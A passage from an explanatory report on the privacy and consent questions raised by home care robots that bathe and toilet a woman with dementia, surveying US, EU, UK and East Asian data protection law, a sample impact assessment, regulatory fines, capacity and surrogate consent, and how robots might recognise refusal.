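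Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, but Meta still agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition. Nevada's health data law is modelled on Washington's but doesn't allow private lawsuits. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counts twenty states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws in effect, several of which tightened their rules on data collection and AI training this year. These laws usually treat health data as sensitive, but many apply only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. Makers of home robots may fall below that threshold, since 1X's 10,000 early orders for its NEO robot would average 200 per state if spread over all fifty.

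### Bills in late 2026

The bill that would change most for Ruth is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, from Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July, but no vote by the full Senate had been reported as of early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

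The bill would protect health data held by companies outside HIPAA. The Petrie-Flom Center's article explains that people could see and correct their data and have it deleted within 30 days. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) adds that companies could not keep data for longer than reasonably necessary, and that HHS would have to write binding rules on how much of it they may use to train AI. Removing a fixed list of identifiers would no longer be enough to make data anonymous, and an expert would have to judge the risk of identifying someone. Because the bill would not change HIPAA, the maker of a robot that Anna bought would face a stricter test for anonymity than the maker of one that her mother's Medicare agency supplied.

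People could not sue under the bill, and HHS would have 18 months to write most of the rules. Even if Congress had passed it this month, those rules would not be due until the middle of 2028. Courts could also strike them down. HHS issued a rule in April 2024 that gave reproductive health records extra protection, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down nationwide in June 2025.

Other bills would do less for people with home care robots. In June lawmakers proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). It isn't clear that the ban would cover what a robot observes. The Senate has also passed a bill that would order HHS to require security measures such as multi-factor login from health care organisations (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190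 million impacted by Change Healthcare*). That could protect recordings held by a Medicare agency.

The federal bills that deal specifically with robots are mostly about China. The GUARD Act would make federal agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries, and keep out any that posed unacceptable security risks. Robots not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears*, 2026). In July the House passed a bill that would ban the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). Neither measure would stop an American maker from sending bathroom footage to annotators.

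At state level, New York's legislature passed a strict health data bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

### Whether to add more rules

The technology industry complains mainly that the rules differ from state to state. The Connected Health Initiative (2023), which represents app companies, called Washington's law "sweeping in scope" and part of an "increasingly complex patchwork". A start-up that sells a few hundred robots in each state has to check dozens of definitions of health data, and a mistake in Illinois can cost $1,000 per person even if nobody was harmed. Makers can also argue that strict consent rules will leave them with too few recordings of frail people, although they could pay volunteers to be recorded.

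The burden of checking so many laws is a better reason for one national standard than for having none. Cassidy's bill wouldn't create a single standard, because it leaves stronger state laws in place.

Not all companies oppose new rules. When the FTC asked in 2020 whether to update its breach rule, it received 26 public comments, and none opposed clarifying that the rule covered health apps. Health insurers' trade groups argued that organisations covered by HIPAA should not face stricter breach duties than competitors that are not covered. A home health agency could make the same argument about a robot maker that sells directly to families.

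The argument for new rules is strongest for intimate footage. Anna can't negotiate the maker's terms, and she can't easily take back a robot that her mother needs to use the toilet. The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that the law should demand more of companies when data reveals more, and warns that cautious regulators will probably give a fertility log and a step count the same protection. A narrower rule could cover only images and sound from washing, toileting and nursing, whoever supplied the robot. It would not cover battery readings or affect most health apps.

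## Data protection law in Europe and East Asia

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects footage of a person bathing whether a hospital, a care agency or a relative supplied the robot. It covers personal data in nearly every industry and has stricter rules for health data. A Californian maker that offers robots to people in the EU must follow it too. The main gap is within the family, because the regulation doesn't apply to purely private use.

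### Why a toilet log is health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. The law's preamble, on EUR-Lex, includes disease risk and physiological state, whether or not the data come from a doctor. A thermal image showing that someone has a fever clearly qualifies. The log entry "toilet, 03:10, assisted" is a less obvious case because it doesn't mention an illness.

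In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain officials to publish declarations of interests online, including their partner's name, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that, after the ruling, data that can reveal sensitive facts indirectly get the same protection as data that state them. In October 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to health in *Lindenapotheke*. It held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may have bought them for someone else. On that reasoning, a record of five assisted toilet visits in one night is also health data.

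Video is slightly harder to classify. According to a Mondaq commentary on the regulators' guidelines for cameras, footage that captures sensitive details by accident isn't automatically special-category data, the GDPR's term for health data and other sensitive types. The guidelines date from January 2020, before the Lithuanian case, so this part may no longer hold. It wouldn't cover a washing robot anyway, since the robot examines Ruth's skin on purpose. The GDPR has no category for nakedness, though, so a picture of a healthy person in the bath may count as ordinary personal data.

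### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply when people use data for purely personal or household activities. If Anna looks at her mother's toilet log on her phone, she needs no legal basis and doesn't have to answer formal requests for copies of the data.

The exemption is narrow. It doesn't cover a home camera that constantly records the street or a neighbour's property, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators (EDPB, 2026). Anna would also lose it if she posted a clip of her mother on a public website. The aide is a harder case. France's regulator tells households that they must inform people who work in the home about cameras and must not film them constantly. Asking for the aide's consent wouldn't solve much, because she could hardly refuse without risking her job.

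The family's exemption from the GDPR does not cover the robot's maker. The regulation's preamble states that the law still applies to companies that "provide the means" for household processing. If the maker stores Ruth's recordings so that Anna can watch them, it must secure them, even though Anna has no duties under the GDPR.

### Two legal grounds for each use

The GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 applies. For each purpose, an organisation needs both an exception and one of the six lawful bases in Article 6.

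Under the GDPR, a care agency can usually keep care records without the client's consent. It can rely on its contract with the client, or on its legitimate interest in caring for them safely, together with the exception for health and social care. This exception applies only if a professional bound by secrecy, or someone with a similar legal duty, handles the data or takes responsibility for it. The agency still has to tell the client what it collects.

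A maker that sells directly to Anna is in a weaker position. It can rely on the contract basis only if the person whose data it processes is a party to the contract, and Ruth didn't sign anything. The maker might claim a legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR, but Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests or for a contract with a relative. The social care exception is hard to apply to a company whose staff have no duty of professional secrecy. The vital interests exception covers people who can't consent, but it is for protecting life, such as telling paramedics what medicines someone takes. That leaves Ruth's explicit consent, which she may be unable to give.

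The GDPR gives makers a strong reason to process data on the robot itself. If the images never reach the maker, the maker is probably not a controller or processor of them and so needs no legal basis.

Training on Ruth's data needs its own legal grounds. Consent must be specific, and Ruth must be able to refuse training and still be washed. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. 1X would therefore be breaking the law if it sold its NEO robot in the EU and trained on people's health data until they opted out, unless another exception applied.

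### An impact assessment for Ruth's bath

Before an organisation uses data in a way that is likely to be high risk, it must assess the effects on the people concerned. The assessment must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. In March 2026 the regulators adopted a draft form for this, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). A public consultation ran until 9 June, and the EDPB plans for national regulators to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it (EDPB, 2026).

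The template lists signs of high risk, and at least four apply to Ruth's bath: sensitive data, a vulnerable person, systematic observation and new technology. Suppose a care agency in an EU country supplies her robot and is the data controller. A shortened version of what it might write follows.

#### Purpose and necessity

The purpose is to wash Ruth safely when nobody can do it by hand. The template has a field for evidence that the processing works and is the least intrusive option. Ruth's aide comes every morning and can wash her without creating any images. The agency can therefore justify a robot wash after an accident at night, but would struggle to justify one in the morning while the aide is there.

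#### The least data that suffices

| Data | Why the robot needs it | Who gets it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and thermal images | Finding soap, water and sore skin | Nobody | A few seconds, in working memory |
| Joint positions | Guiding the flannel | Nobody | Until the wash ends |
| Sound | Hearing "stop" or a cry of pain | Nobody | A few seconds |
| Force readings | Limiting pressure, and explaining a bruise | The agency's manager, after telling Ruth, Anna and the aide | 30 days |
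| Care note: done or refused, sore places | Planning the next wash | The aide, and a nurse if needed | As long as national law requires for care records |
| Error codes and motor temperatures | Repairs | The maker | 90 days |

The GDPR leaves the choice of retention periods to the controller, who must keep them as short as the purpose allows and justify them. The table omits video for training because the robot can wash someone without it. Under the rule on data protection by default, the robot should arrive with recording for training switched off.

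#### Risks and measures

The agency scores each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity and likelihood, then multiplies the two scores. It treats a result of 8 or more as high risk. These numbers are judgements, and another agency might reasonably choose different ones.

| Risk | Before | Measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder watches the wash | 4 × 2 = 8 | The robot's radios stay off during a wash, except for an alarm | 4 × 1 = 4 |
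| Staff look at pictures without good reason | 4 × 3 = 12 | The robot stores no pictures | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| A wrong guess, such as "infection", enters Ruth's record | 2 × 3 = 6 | A nurse confirms it first | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Ruth has a bruise that nobody can explain | 3 × 2 = 6 | The robot keeps force readings | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| The robot goes on washing her after she refuses | 4 × 3 = 12 | It stops at any "no" or push | 4 × 2 = 8 |

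#### What remains

The last risk stays high because robots don't yet recognise refusal reliably. If the agency can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more for a complex case. Alternatively, the agency could have an aide present at every robot wash until a trial shows that the robot stops when it should. That removes much of the benefit for Ruth, who needs the robot most when she is alone at night, but it is the safer way to begin.

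The agency should also ask the people concerned for their views, where appropriate. It should ask both Anna and the aide, and ask Ruth on a good morning.

### Other EU laws and their dates

The GDPR governs the data, and several newer laws govern the robot that collects it. Their dates stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Safety and clinical evidence for products with a medical purpose | Since 26 May 2021 |
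| Data Act | Users' access to data from connected products | Since 12 September 2025; design rules cover products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Physical safety of machines | From 20 January 2027 |
| European Health Data Space | Patients' access to records, and reuse of health data for research | In force since March 2025; generally applies from 26 March 2027, but most duties on records and research start in 2029 or 2031 |
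| AI Act | Risky uses of AI | In stages; most high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Data Act gives rights to the product's user, meaning whoever owns or rents it, which here is Anna. She can ask the maker for the readings her robot produces and have them sent to another company, such as a repair firm. But most of the readings are about Ruth, so the maker may hand them over only with a valid legal basis under the GDPR. The Act doesn't cover conclusions the maker has drawn, such as a frailty score, and it exempts most small makers.

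Whether a robot is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A robot that only washes people may not be one. If its maker advertises that it detects urinary infections, it probably is, and the maker then needs clinical evidence. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because their own rules cover security.

For other robots, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The flaw in DJI's robot vacuums might not have triggered this duty, since the man who found it wasn't an attacker. It could still have been a reportable breach under the GDPR, which gives controllers 72 hours to tell the regulator about unauthorised access unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

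The European Health Data Space could make data from care robots available for medical research. Companies that make products for the care sector, except very small firms, may have to supply data for approved projects. People will have a right to opt out.

The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules this summer. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Most high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which must instead meet requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements will probably cover a robot that washes people if it isn't a medical device.

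One high-risk category includes software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, but not software that detects pain. A robot could therefore fall within the category if it stopped because Ruth looked ashamed, but would not if it stopped because her face showed pain. This could discourage developers from building robots that stop when a person looks ashamed, which would be a useful feature.

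A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits companies from marketing AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also prohibits anyone from using a system professionally for that purpose. A company could not sell a program designed to turn Ruth's stick figure into a nude picture of her, but the ban doesn't cover someone who makes such a picture purely privately.

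### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, a draft leaked that month would have limited the definition of health data to data that directly reveal a person's health. Toilet logs might then have lost their special protection. The published proposal kept the existing definition.

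EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. The European Parliament hadn't yet settled its own position, and the three institutions can't start final negotiations until it does. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the groups in Parliament as still far apart in early October. The current GDPR applies until an amendment passes.

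The campaign group noyb objects most strongly to an article on AI. It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking people, because the law would presume they have a legitimate interest. People would keep a right to object, but that is of little use to someone who doesn't know a company has their data.

The change would probably matter less for bathing video than for old social media posts. A legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, so the video would still need an exception under Article 9. The Commission's proposed exception for AI required developers to try to keep sensitive data out and to remove any they found. Removing the health data from a bathing video would leave little to train on. The risk to Ruth will be greater if the final law drops that requirement.

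The proposal would also relax breach reporting, requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, within 96 hours. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes the regulators' template as part of a wider effort to make compliance easier, which should help small care agencies more than large robot makers.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, added a lawful basis called recognised legitimate interests, which include safeguarding a vulnerable adult. An organisation that relies on this basis doesn't have to weigh its interest against the person's rights, as it normally would. This could make it easier to justify sending an alert about suspected neglect. The organisation still needs a separate condition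 to process health data, and the new basis doesn't justify routine filming.

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, the Data Act or the European Health Data Space. Its product security law, in force since April 2024, bans easily guessed default passwords and makes companies state how long they will supply security updates. DJI could have met both requirements and still had the flaw in its servers. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act governs who may agree on Ruth's behalf.

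### Japan, South Korea and China

All three countries have general data protection laws, and none of these laws regulates what a family does privately at home. They differ more over which data count as sensitive.

Japan's law has a category called special care-required personal information, which includes medical history, disability and the results of medical examinations. A company normally needs consent before collecting it. The regulator's guidelines exclude information that only allows someone to infer a sensitive fact. A diagnosis of dementia would therefore fall into the category, but a log of toilet visits probably wouldn't, although EU law would treat it as sensitive. The Japanese rule also doesn't require consent to film a condition that is plain from someone's appearance, such as an amputated leg, though the company must still state why it collects the data.

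Since 2022, Japan's long-term care insurance has covered devices that predict when someone needs the toilet. Bathing, toileting and monitoring are also among the government's priority areas for care technology. Care homes can earn extra payments for using monitoring devices, but they must explain the devices to residents or their families and obtain consent. They may switch a device off if the family prefers. This consent requirement is more useful to a resident than the general law because it applies to a particular device in a particular room. In January 2026 Japan's regulator proposed financial penalties for serious violations. It also proposed dropping the consent requirement for sharing data used only for statistics, which would include some AI development.

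South Korea treats health information as sensitive, so companies need separate consent to use it unless a law allows the use. Since September 2023, its rules for cameras on moving machines, such as robots and drones, have banned filming people in baths, toilets and changing rooms open to the general public, except in emergencies such as a rescue. The ban doesn't apply to people's own bathrooms, and it is unclear whether it covers shared bathrooms in care homes. South Korea has also required cameras in most nursing homes since 2023, mainly to deter abuse, but exempts providers that deliver care only in people's own homes.

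The definition of sensitive information in China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, suits intimate care best. It covers information that could easily harm a person's dignity or safety if leaked, and it gives medical and health information as an example. A picture of someone in the bath meets that test even if it reveals nothing about their health. To process such information, companies need a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and separate consent, and they must carry out an impact assessment. The law relies heavily on consent, which is a weakness in Ruth's case.

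China's government is also promoting the use of these robots in homes. In June 2025 two ministries launched a pilot programme for elderly care robots that runs until 2027. Projects aimed at private homes must place robots with at least 200 households for at least six months. A programme of that size could produce better evidence about intimate care than laboratory studies if the ministries also ask what the robots recorded and publish the findings.

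### Standards for care robots

Makers often follow technical standards even when no law or buyer requires them. In 2025 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310, a China-led standard for robots that assist people in connected homes. It sets performance criteria for functions such as health monitoring, emergency alerts, communication with relatives and help with mobility, and for reliability, accessibility and noise. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers the physical safety of personal care robots.

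Neither standard is mainly about data, so a robot could meet both and still send its maker pictures of every bath. A family that sees "certified care robot" on a box should therefore ask which standard the certificate refers to. A standard for intimate care could set limits that a laboratory can test, such as how long images stay in memory and whether the cameras can run while an operator is connected.

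### Fines so far

No regulator in Europe or East Asia is publicly known to have issued a fine over a care robot. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cases about cameras, care providers and remote access give some idea of how regulators might treat a care robot.

In the closest case, Sweden's data protection authority fined the social welfare committee of Gnosjö, a small municipality, 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) in 2020 for filming a resident in the bedroom of a home for people with disabilities. The committee wanted to keep the resident and staff safe, but the authority found that it had no legal basis for the camera and hadn't done an impact assessment. A care agency would be making the same mistakes if it put a robot with cameras in a bathroom without a legal basis or an impact assessment.

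Fines for private individuals are small. According to ODO 24's *Video surveillance and GDPR*, Spain's regulator has fined people between €300 and €5,000 for home cameras that filmed shared or public areas. The highest fine was for a camera that covered a residential complex's swimming pool. Poland's regulator has ruled against such cameras without imposing fines.

Security failures in health and care services have led to larger fines. Ireland fined the nursing home group Virtue Integrated Elder Care €100,000 after someone broke into an email account containing residents' data. In March 2025 the UK regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack. The stolen data included instructions for getting into the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. Advanced was a processor, so a robot maker can't assume that only the care agency would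 be fined.

EU rules on data transfers can also apply when someone outside the EU views data remotely. In May 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, partly because staff in China could open European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. The same issue would arise if a robot's remote operator watched a bath in Germany from a country without an EU adequacy decision (a formal finding that the country protects data well enough), even if no recording left Germany.

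In 2025, two South Korean government agencies tested six robot vacuums, found security flaws in models from Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs that could expose users' photos, and asked the makers to fix them. That November, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 internet-connected cameras, some of them in private homes. Two of the suspects had allegedly sold sexual footage to a foreign website, and the footage had spread before the arrests.

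## Consent when the person being cared for cannot fully understand

Health data laws in Washington State, Europe and China rely on the consent of the person whose data a company collects. Ruth can usually tell a carer whether she wants a wash, but she probably can't follow an explanation of how a company would use video of that wash to train a model. It is less clear which of these decisions Anna may make for her, and how much Ruth's own yes or no should count once Anna has decided.

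### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees freely and has the capacity to decide. The second condition is easy to overlook. If only the robot can get Ruth to the toilet at three in the morning, her consent to its cameras following her there isn't very free. During the day her aide can wash her by hand, so she loses little by refusing the robot and her consent to using it is more meaningful.

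American clinicians usually assess capacity by checking four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1988. Ruth might show all four when someone offers her a wash, but none when someone asks to use her data for training.

| Ability | "Would you like a wash now?" | "May the maker train its robots on the video?" |
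|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She can repeat that the robot will wash her with warm water | She would have to explain that strangers may look at the video |
| Appreciation | She knows that she is the one who is wet | She would have to grasp that the naked woman in the video is her |
| Reasoning | She would rather have her tea first | She would have to weigh help for future patients against her own privacy |
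| Expressing a choice | She holds out her arm, or says no | She would have to give an answer that she still gave 20 minutes later |

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar test. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Retaining it briefly is enough, so forgetting the conversation by lunchtime doesn't mean Ruth fails the test.

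A person may have the capacity to make one decision but not another, and that capacity can change over time. In a 2011 study of 188 people with Alzheimer's disease by Scott Kim and colleagues, psychiatrists judged 106 incapable of consenting to a drug trial, but judged 40 of those 106 capable of choosing someone to make research decisions for them. A doctor's letter saying that Ruth "lacks capacity" is therefore of little use to Anna unless it names the decision. The letter may also be out of date by the following week, because an infection can make Ruth much more confused for a few days.

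Many clinicians want to see clearer reasoning when a choice could do more harm. A missed wash rarely does much harm within a few hours, so they would accept Ruth's "no" even if she gave little reason for it. Letting strangers watch video of her undressed is hard to undo, so a "yes" to that needs much clearer reasoning. Some ethicists find it odd that a person could be competent to refuse something but not to agree to it. This matters little for training video, since the robot's maker can manage without hers.

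### Consent given early in the illness

Ruth could have written down her own wishes soon after her diagnosis, but she might not have foreseen the robot. Somebody who agreed to "monitoring" five years ago may have had a pendant alarm in mind. English law lets people refuse medical treatment in advance, but a statement agreeing to future filming is only evidence of their wishes, which whoever decides later must consider.

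Earlier wishes can also conflict with what the person wants now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values people held while competent should govern their care later, even if they now seem to want something else. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that this could make carers sacrifice the patient's current interests. The dispute is hard to settle if a woman once wrote "no machine is to touch me" and now enjoys the warm water when a robot bathes her. It is much easier if she once agreed to recording and now hates the camera, because on either view very little is lost by switching the recording off.

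Clara Berridge of the University of Washington has tested a way for families to discuss care technology while the person with dementia can still take part. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes Let's Talk Tech, a web application that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease works through with a relative or another close supporter. No professional needs to be present. The application explains the main benefits and risks of location trackers, activity sensors, web cameras and AI companion robots, and describes some alternatives. The person with dementia records which technologies are acceptable and on what conditions, and the pair can change the summary later. Of the 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished.

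In the pilot, the relatives learned the most. Their knowledge of what the person with Alzheimer's wanted became 30.5 per cent more accurate, Berridge (2024) reports in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*. The people with Alzheimer's improved their understanding of only two of the four technologies, according to Berridge (2024) in *Let's Talk Tech*. The pilot had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice. A larger trial plans to randomly assign 120 pairs to two groups, according to its registry entry, *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*. That trial began in February 2025, according to PlainTrial's copy of the entry, and its results don't seem to be public yet.

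Berridge and Turner (2024), in *“Let’s Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age*, also found that participants' choices differed from one technology to the next. If Ruth once accepted a door sensor, Anna can't infer much about whether she would accept a camera. The tool had no questions about robots that wash people, so a family would have to add its own, such as who may see Ruth undressed and whether anyone may keep the pictures.

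Ruth's family is unlike most in the pilot, where all but one of the pairs were couples. Adult children may be worse at this than partners. In an earlier study of parents and their adult children, Berridge found that whenever the two disagreed about trackers, sensors or web cameras, the child was in favour. One participant said, "I would love it and my mom would hate it." All the children underestimated how well their parents could understand the basic functions.

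A written record is harder to ignore if someone else has a copy. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed a sample report to 32 clinicians, and 30 of them would want such reports from their own patients. Ten of the 15 care partners in the study wanted to share their reports with other family members.

### A surrogate, and the person's best interests

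A surrogate in the United States is usually expected to decide as the patient would have decided or, if nobody can tell what that would be, to do what is best for the patient. Relatives are not very good at predicting what the patient would have decided. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about hypothetical medical treatment, and found that the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. A surrogate such as Anna also has interests of her own. She wants to sleep, and she may be more comfortable with a camera in the bathroom than the person it films.

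The Mental Capacity Act gives decision-makers more guidance on how to decide. They must assume that Ruth has capacity until they have reason to think otherwise, and must first take all practicable steps to help her decide for herself. If she can't, they must act in her best interests, considering her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consulting the people who care for her. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would do. Ordinary care doesn't require a court's permission. An aide who washes Ruth decides whether that wash is in her best interests, unless Anna holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, in which case Anna usually decides.

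The Act protects carers who reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that what they are doing is in her best interests. A robot has no beliefs, so if it washes Ruth alone at night, the only human judgement involved is the one written into the care plan weeks before by someone who didn't see her that night. It isn't obvious whom the Act would protect or hold responsible.

The best-interests standard also gives less clear guidance on data than on washing. Washing plainly benefits Ruth, and Anna can see whether it went well. A stored recording may have no effect on Ruth for years and then leak.

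### Helping her decide, and asking again each time

In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision herself, with help. In 2015 Texas became the first American state to recognise formal agreements for such support. For Ruth, the help might be short sentences, a photograph of the basin, a quiet time of day and her daughter beside her. Such help can extend her abilities only so far, and a helper can steer her without meaning to. The robot is a particularly poor helper for decisions about its own camera, because its maker wrote the explanation it gives.

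Process consent means seeking agreement again at each encounter. In 2007, Jan Dewing, a British nursing researcher, described a version for research with people who have dementia. The researcher learns how the person normally shows comfort and discomfort, seeks agreement in a way that suits them, and keeps checking that they still agree. This approach suits washing very well, because Ruth is there and can show what she wants.

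In Berridge's pilot, 26 of the 29 people with mild Alzheimer's wanted to be able to stop using a technology that made them uncomfortable, and 25 wanted to be able to pause it. Twenty-one wanted someone to ask them again later whether their feelings had changed, three were unsure and five did not want that. If someone does not want to be asked again, a household could respect that by asking less often about the equipment, while still asking before each wash.

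Repeated questions can wear someone down. Suppose Ruth doesn't follow the question and says yes three times in ten, more or less at random. If the robot asks five times, the chance of at least one yes is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

so the robot would "get consent" on five mornings out of six from a person who had not made any decision. A limit of two attempts brings this down to 51 per cent, which is still too high to rely on the word alone. What Ruth does next matters more. When the New Hampshire robot offered Brian Marquis his exercises, he said yes and then stood up, as ABC News reported, and standing up is better evidence than the yes. It may also help to offer two real alternatives, such as a wash now or a wash with the aide at eight.

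Process consent can't cover training, because the maker's engineers might use a recording months later in another country, when Ruth can't refuse by turning her head away.

### Can Anna share recordings for the maker's benefit?

Anna's authority over care must include some authority over data, or she could not accept any robot. She can reasonably let the robot track her mother's arms and let a nurse see a photograph of a sore. Using the data to train the next model is different because it mainly benefits the maker and its future customers.

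There is a serious case for letting Ruth's surrogate agree anyway. If surrogates could never agree, the shortage of recordings from people who receive care would be worst among those with advanced dementia. Ruth may have been someone who gave blood for 30 years and would have liked to be useful. English courts have sometimes counted a benefit to others as part of a person's own interests. In *Re Y*, reported in 1997, a court allowed doctors to take bone marrow from a severely disabled woman who could not consent, for her seriously ill sister. It reasoned that if her sister lived, the woman would benefit because her family would stay close.

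That argument doesn't extend easily from Ruth's sister to a robot maker. A surrogate has to act for the person she represents, and Ruth loses nothing if her data isn't used for training, as long as the maker still supplies the robot. HIPAA treats a personal representative as if she were the patient, but only for information relevant to the decisions she is entitled to make. If the maker offers a discount for sharing data, Anna also has a financial reason to say yes.

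Under the Mental Capacity Act, a researcher who wanted to film people who can't consent would normally need approval from a recognised ethics committee and would have to consult someone who knows each person. The researcher would have to stop filming anyone who appeared to object. If the project offered a person no benefit, it could not interfere significantly with their privacy, a condition that would be hard to meet when filming them bathing. A robot maker that collects the same footage through an app setting may avoid these requirements by calling it product improvement.

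A surrogate's consent to care should not count as consent to training on intimate recordings. An exception seems fair if Ruth clearly said, while she could still understand the choice, that she wanted to contribute, she isn't objecting now, and someone independent of both Anna and the maker agrees. In Europe the maker would still have to comply with data protection law, which doesn't always depend on consent.

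### When the refusal isn't in words

Assent is agreement, and dissent is refusal, shown by someone who can't give legally valid consent. Nurses have long studied dissent during care. In 1999 Ellen Mahoney and colleagues published a scale for resistance to care in advanced dementia, made up of 13 behaviours, including turning away, pulling away, pushing, clenching, crying and saying no.

The same behaviour can have several causes. If Ruth pulls the towel over herself, she may be ashamed, cold or finished. If she shouts, the water may be too hot. A carer will carry on if they treat all this as a symptom of dementia, or leave her dirty if they treat it as a final refusal. Often she is objecting to the method of washing. In 2004 Philip Sloane and colleagues reported a randomised trial with nursing home residents who became distressed during bathing. Aggressive incidents fell by 53 per cent when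 staff adapted the shower to the person, and by 60 per cent when they washed residents in bed under warm, damp towels.

A robot doesn't need to know the cause before it stops. It can take the flannel away, cover her and wait, and the aide or the robot can try to find the reason afterwards. Stopping by mistake is a smaller problem than failing to stop. If the robot stopped wrongly three times in a 20-minute wash and paused 30 seconds each time, the wash would take a minute and a half longer.

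Missed refusals are the larger problem. At the I-Support bathing robot's best accuracy, 84 per cent, a robot would miss three "stops" in a row more often than the 0.4 per cent of the time expected if the errors were independent, because whatever garbled the first "stop", such as running water or a hand over the mouth, would probably garble the others. The robot should therefore combine words with movement and force, and stop if any of them suggests a refusal.

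A robot that washes people already has the sensors to detect obvious distress, but it may miss the quiet distress of someone who goes rigid and stares at the wall. Kadem and colleagues describe one system that combines pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature to detect agitation before it is visible, and another that trains a separate model for each person from a wristband, motion sensors and pressure mats. To protect Ruth's right to refuse through quiet distress, the robot would have to measure her far more closely, all day, and keep a model of how she looks when she is upset. She might well object to this monitoring too if she understood it.

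For a first generation of robots, it seems wiser to use only the sensors needed for washing, have the robot stop readily, and keep someone who knows Ruth nearby. Even then, the robot can't stop sensing as soon as she refuses. If she is standing at the basin when she pushes the robot away, it has to see and hold her until she is sitting down.

Sometimes a wash can't wait, since stool left on the skin can cause sores. In English law, using force to do something a person is resisting counts as restraint. Carers may restrain the person only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate. Someone in the room has to make that judgement, so a robot should never wash anyone who is resisting and should call somebody instead.

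The wording of the log also matters, because an entry such as "Resisted care" can end up in a person's care home application. "Declined wash, 07:05, water may have been cold" describes the same event and gives the next carer something to try.

### What the care-home camera laws allow

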